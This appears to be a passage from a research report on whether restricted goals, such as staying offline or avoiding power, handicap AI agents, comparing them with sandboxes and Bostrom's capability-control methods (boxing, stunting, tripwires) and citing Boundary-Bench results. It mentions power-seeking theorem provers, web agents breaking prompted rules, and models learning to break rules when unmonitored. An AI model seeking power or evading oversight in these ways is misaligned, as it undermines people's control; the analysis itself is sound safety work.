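Suppose a paperclip maximiser's intelligence had to be limited, because any more intelligent agent would notice that paperclips are pointless and lose interest. The paid agent could be more intelligent, since it can find paperclips pointless and still want the money. It would then outperform the maximiser, and the strong form would be false.

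The comparison is meant to exclude the difficulty of the goal itself. One of Arbital's example agents wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, which a person hired to do the same job couldn't achieve either. Another wants a scrambled numerical summary of the entire universe to equal zero, and a paid person wouldn't know how to arrange that. If such failures counted, every impossible goal would refute the thesis, and we would learn nothing from them about the effect of wanting something.

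This allowance covers only the work of finding outward actions that achieve the goal. An agent might also have trouble keeping its goal or designing a successor that shares it. Arbital counts special difficulties like these against the thesis. Without this condition, a defender could explain away any failure as part of the goal's difficulty.

Arbital also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. The strong form should cover a rule against opening a network connection, because that rule concerns outward actions, but it probably doesn't cover a rule against ever thinking about the network.

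### Goals that forbid gaining power

Restrictions on power and resources are a harder case than a ban on using the network for one task. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. For example, an agent with a goal for the future usually has a reason to still exist then. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis by Alex Turner, describes a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing resources because each extra computer makes it slightly more likely to settle the formal conjecture it was built to prove or disprove.

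A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a comment on *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that is asked to make exactly ten paperclips but could still cover the universe with computing machinery to do so. To stop the AI from acquiring the machinery, the goal would have to restrict the means as well as the number of paperclips.

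An agent could have such a restriction as a final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions "an intrinsic aversion to power" as one of the goals that high intelligence doesn't guarantee. By the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence shouldn't exclude it either. But a complete ban on gaining power might fall under Armstrong's exceptions to the thesis. Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining power, so the ban would forbid the agent from becoming smarter, and the goal would refer to the agent's own intelligence. A ban on acquiring money or computers avoids this problem.

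Whether a restricted goal handicaps its holder depends on what one measures. Suppose one theorem prover buys all the computers it can and proves 90 theorems, while an equally skilled one refuses to buy any and proves 60. Someone who wants theorems, however they are proved, will call the refusal a handicap. But the second prover wants theorems proved without additional computers, and by that standard the first has proved nothing of value. A mathematician who is paid only for theorems proved without additional computers would face the same restriction. If the mathematician also proves only 60, this example doesn't refute the strong form.

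Researchers also disagree about how much usefulness an agent would lose if its goals were restricted. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the argument that useful goals for which power has no value are hard to find. Tarsney thinks the idea that power helps with most goals is partly true, but he proves that this idea can't be used to rank all the options an agent might face. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An aversion to power might therefore make almost no difference to an agent booking flights but a large difference to one competing with governments.

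### Why the measurements might be irrelevant

Bostrom's book divides methods for controlling an AI into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains that capability control is supposed to keep people safe whatever the system's goals are. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 13* lists the main types of capability control. Boxing limits the system's contact with the outside world, and stunting limits its abilities or information. Tripwires shut the system down if it crosses a boundary, and incentive methods give it reasons to cooperate.

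The restrictions in this report are mostly forms of capability control. A sandbox is a mild form of boxing. A fallback resembles stunting, except that it replaces the model for some requests instead of weakening it. Training an agent to use little authority is an attempt at motivation selection. So is what Bostrom calls domesticity, in which the AI's goals limit how much of the world it wants to interfere with. Capability control and motivation selection can be combined, for example by boxing an AI that also has no wish to leave the box.

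If a sandbox doesn't change an agent's goals, a change in goals can't explain a drop in success inside it. As far as anyone can tell, the agents in Boundary-Bench had the same goals under every policy, but some of their actions stopped working.

Usefulness scores take the model's aims as given, and a benchmark checks only whether the task was completed. Suppose an agent's own goal is to finish a task without using the network. If the task required going online, the agent would rather stop, but the benchmark would record a failure. If the agent went online and finished, the benchmark would record a success even though the agent had failed by its own standard. The task success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well this agent achieves its goal.

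Armstrong gives the example of someone held at gunpoint, who will put great effort into whatever the gunman demands, down to the small details. The person's final goal for the moment is to avoid being shot, and the demands become intermediate goals. The threat changes what the person is trying to do but doesn't make them any more or less intelligent. A sandbox blocks an agent's actions without changing its goals, so measuring how much it lowers task success is a poor way to find out whether restricted goals make an agent worse at planning.

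These points show that nobody has measured the effect of holding a restricted goal, but the sandbox figures may still help estimate it. A sandbox and a restricted goal can take away the same options, and when they do, some of the losses should be the same.

### What anyone who keeps the rule would lose

As in the previous section, let B be the plans that keep a rule and V(p) the value of plan p's result. A perfect sandbox makes every plan outside B fail. An agent that would never break the rule could carry out those plans but doesn't choose them. A paid outsider who forfeits the fee by breaking the rule avoids them as well. If all three plan perfectly, each gets

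the highest V(p) in B

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, nearly all the additional checks that agents failed under network isolation needed a connection. An agent with the goal "do the task without open network access" that refused to go online on principle would have failed those checks too, as would a contractor paid a large fee to stay offline. The failures come from combining the task with the rule, whatever the reason for following it.

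Most of the impossible tasks in Boundary-Bench look even more like Arbital's apples, because they require a change that the policy forbids. A single goal that combined the instruction and the policy would contradict itself. No one who kept to the policy could properly complete these tasks, however clever they were or however much they liked the policy.

To see which losses would count against the strong form, let U be an unrestricted agent's success rate. Let P be the rate of an equally able agent that someone pays to keep the rule, and H the rate of one that wants to keep it for its own sake. Then

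U − H = (U − P) + (P − H)

U − P is the loss due to the difficulty of the restricted goal. Only a positive P − H counts against the strong form. The invented cases below show why the total loss, U − H, isn't enough to test it.

| Case | Unrestricted (U) | Paid to keep the rule (P) | Wants to keep the rule (H) | Total loss | Loss that counts against the strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 points | 0 |
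| B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 20 points | 0 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 20 points | 10 points |

Cases B and C have the same total loss, but only C is a problem for the thesis. Sandbox experiments can give a rough estimate of U − P but not of P − H, because no agent in them is known to hold the rule as a final goal.

The sandbox figures are probably too high even as an estimate of U − P. Of the five kinds of loss in the previous section, impossible tasks and detours would affect anyone who kept the rule. Losses from not knowing the rule would disappear, since neither a paid outsider nor a willing agent has to discover it from error messages. Losses from a checker's false denials would disappear too, though an agent could make a similar mistake by applying its own rule too broadly. The loss from handing work to a weaker model has no obvious counterpart for either the outsider or the willing agent.

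The comparison also assumes that the agent treats the rule as absolute. Suppose it values finishing a task at 10 and breaking the rule at −4. If it can't finish any other way, it will break the rule, because the total of 6 is better than 0. If it valued breaking the rule at −15, it would leave the task undone. An agent with only a mild dislike of using the network would therefore lose fewer tasks than a sandboxed agent, but it would sometimes go online.

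P − H could be positive if an agent that wants to stay offline keeps finding excuses to connect and has to spend part of its effort checking its own reasoning. It could also be positive if the agent delegates work to other agents and can't get them to share its rule. If a paid agent had less of this trouble, the difference would count against the strong form. Work that is slower because the offline route is longer would not count against it.

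Slutzky and colleagues found that safe behaviour is harder to carry over to new tasks. Part of that difficulty belongs to the goal, even if it makes restrained agents harder to train. When a small change in the task calls for a very different safe strategy, a paid outsider has to find the new strategy too.

### Possible goals and competitive goals

In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko (2016) suspects that supporters of the orthogonality thesis defend a version that is true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible. If the thesis covers only the goals that powerful agents can have, it is a tautology. If it covers every goal that our present understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, he thinks it is probably false, because a better understanding may exclude more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that the important arguments need only a few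 possibilities, such as a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser, and survive if some strange goals turn out to be impossible.

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, finds the same ambiguity in Bostrom's words "could in principle". Every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible, even if some are far more natural and likely than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, explicitly separates what is possible from what is likely. It grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but denies that such a goal would remain dominant under realistic training, self-modification and competition.

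The essay's argument is partly about cost. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep the idea of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and must resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Rivals that care directly about intelligence and power avoid this work and may win. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* gives a simpler version of the argument, in which an AI that puts no effort into making paperclips gets better at surviving and eventually displaces those that do.

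These arguments combine two disadvantages that the paid-outsider test would separate. If keeping a goal intact took special effort, and more for some goals than for others, that would be evidence against the strong form. But if the agent only spends resources on paperclips that a rival spends on growth, that isn't evidence against the strong form, because the agent may lose to the rival and still be as good at making paperclips as anyone in its position could be.

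Arbital has a good answer to part of the argument from competition. A paperclip maximiser can pursue science and wealth without valuing them for their own sake, because it can see that both will lead to more paperclips later. It can therefore, "for now", do much of what a power-hungry rival does. This answer doesn't apply to an agent whose goal forbids gaining power, because gaining power is what it would need to copy. Restricted goals are therefore more vulnerable to competition than pointless goals like making paperclips.

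Here the measured costs become relevant. In comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky discuss what a small loss of efficiency would do in a race. Christiano imagines two projects whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, with the more productive one taking over the world. He estimates that a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. If the variation follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of winning with a proportional disadvantage d is

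Φ( ln(1 − d) / (√2 × ln 2) )

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The same formula can be applied to larger losses.

| Loss of productivity | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 48% |
| 9% | 46% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 24% |

The losses of 9% and 25% match the shares of successes that Grok 4.5 in Grok Build and GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, respectively, lost under the strictest Boundary-Bench policy. The comparison is crude, because a benchmark success rate is not the same as a project's productivity. The results also depend heavily on how much luck affects productivity. If productivity typically varied by only 10%, a project with a 5% disadvantage would win about 35% of the time, and one with a 25% disadvantage about 2%. Christiano notes that the disadvantage matters more with more competitors, or over a longer period in which luck averages out.

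He considers a 5% loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He is more worried that people will estimate an approach to be 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. This is a reason to be cautious about extending sandbox results to much more ambitious projects, since a coding agent without network access loses some downloads, but a large project that refuses all additional resources could lose nearly all its effectiveness.

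Whether there is a race at all depends on the surroundings. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around and conclude that the full thesis applies to it. Among many equally strong rivals, they expect an AI to give up almost all of its original goal in favour of one that helps it survive. (They use "strong" for the claim that nearly any goal and intelligence level are compatible in *every* environment, which is different from Arbital's strong form.)

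Their examples also show how a restriction can help in competition. An AI promises to reward Alice for treating it well, but Alice can foresee that once she has done so, the AI will have no reason to keep its promise. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it and both may gain. Bostrom makes a similar point about agents that might miss good deals because partners can't rely on them. A customer might likewise hand its payroll system only to an agent that reliably leaves the salaries alone. Benchmarks that give every agent the same tasks can't measure this advantage, because no one has to decide whether to trust the agent with the work.

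### When the goal comes from a prompt

The distinction between imposed and held restrictions may be less clear for language-model agents. As Tarsney describes these agents, a user states an objective in ordinary language and the model plans how to achieve it, so the objective also comes from outside. If a prompt asks an agent to fix a bug without going online, the task and the rule are in the same sentence, and it seems arbitrary to call one the agent's goal and the other a restriction on it.

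But where a goal came from doesn't determine what keeps it in force. People, for example, get many of their goals from parents and employers. An agent can still break a rule in its prompt, as the web agents often did, but it can't break one that a sandbox enforces. The objection does show that a prompted rule is closer than a sandbox to a restriction the agent itself holds.

It also suggests that a model which does whatever its prompt asks resembles Arbital's paid outsider, or the employee in another of Armstrong's examples who carries out a company's projects to earn money for other goals. If so, an agent that faithfully follows a prompted rule could provide an estimate of P, but there would still be no estimate of H, which requires an agent that wants to keep the rule for its own sake.

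Taylor goes further, arguing that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. One of her arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce identical choices. Suppose an agent would gain 8 points by going online. It stays offline if it sees a 10% chance of a penalty it values at −100, because the expected penalty is 10 points. It also stays offline if it sees a 20% chance of a penalty it values at −50. An observer can't tell from this choice alone which combination the agent has.

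An agent that never goes online might similarly expect to be caught, or might dislike going online even when nobody is watching. The difference may not matter for predicting how many tasks it loses today, but it matters a lot if the monitoring stops. Taylor's argument makes it harder to identify restrictions an agent holds itself, but it doesn't make them the same as restrictions imposed on it.

She also argues that greater intelligence changes the terms in which an agent understands its goals. A rule against reading payroll data becomes less clear once the agent learns to infer salaries from tax records and office budgets, because it then has to decide whether the inference breaks the rule. A paid outsider would face much the same decision, so at least part of this extra work comes from the difficulty of the goal itself.

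### When limits in training become goals

A restriction imposed on an agent from outside could become part of the agent itself. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the threatened person into one AI, with one part checking progress towards a goal and punishing the rest for falling short. If the threatened part is anything like a human, he expects it to soon adopt the imposed goals as its own, making the gunman unnecessary. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a model in training for attempting blocked actions, as Tu and Tu did.

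If this happens, the drop in task success that an external limit causes during training could be the early part of the drop caused by a goal that the agent later holds. Boundary-Bench doesn't measure this, because its agents had finished training and encountered the sandbox only during the test. Training can also teach a model something other than the intended rule. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalising power-seeking could inadvertently reward a model for seeking power discreetly, or where no one is monitoring closely. A model that learned this might lose few tasks on a benchmark because it broke the rule whenever it could do so without being caught.

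Training under a restriction can change an agent's abilities as well as its goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are not absolutely separate, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same is true of agents, a model trained offline may become good at compiling programs from source but never learn to search the web efficiently, while a model trained with internet access may have the opposite strengths.

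This makes the paid-outsider test harder to apply, since the test compares agents of equal ability. If the offline model did better than a paid generalist at offline work, the reason might be practice rather than its goal of staying offline. If it did worse, poor training could explain the result just as plausibly as a handicap caused by the goal.
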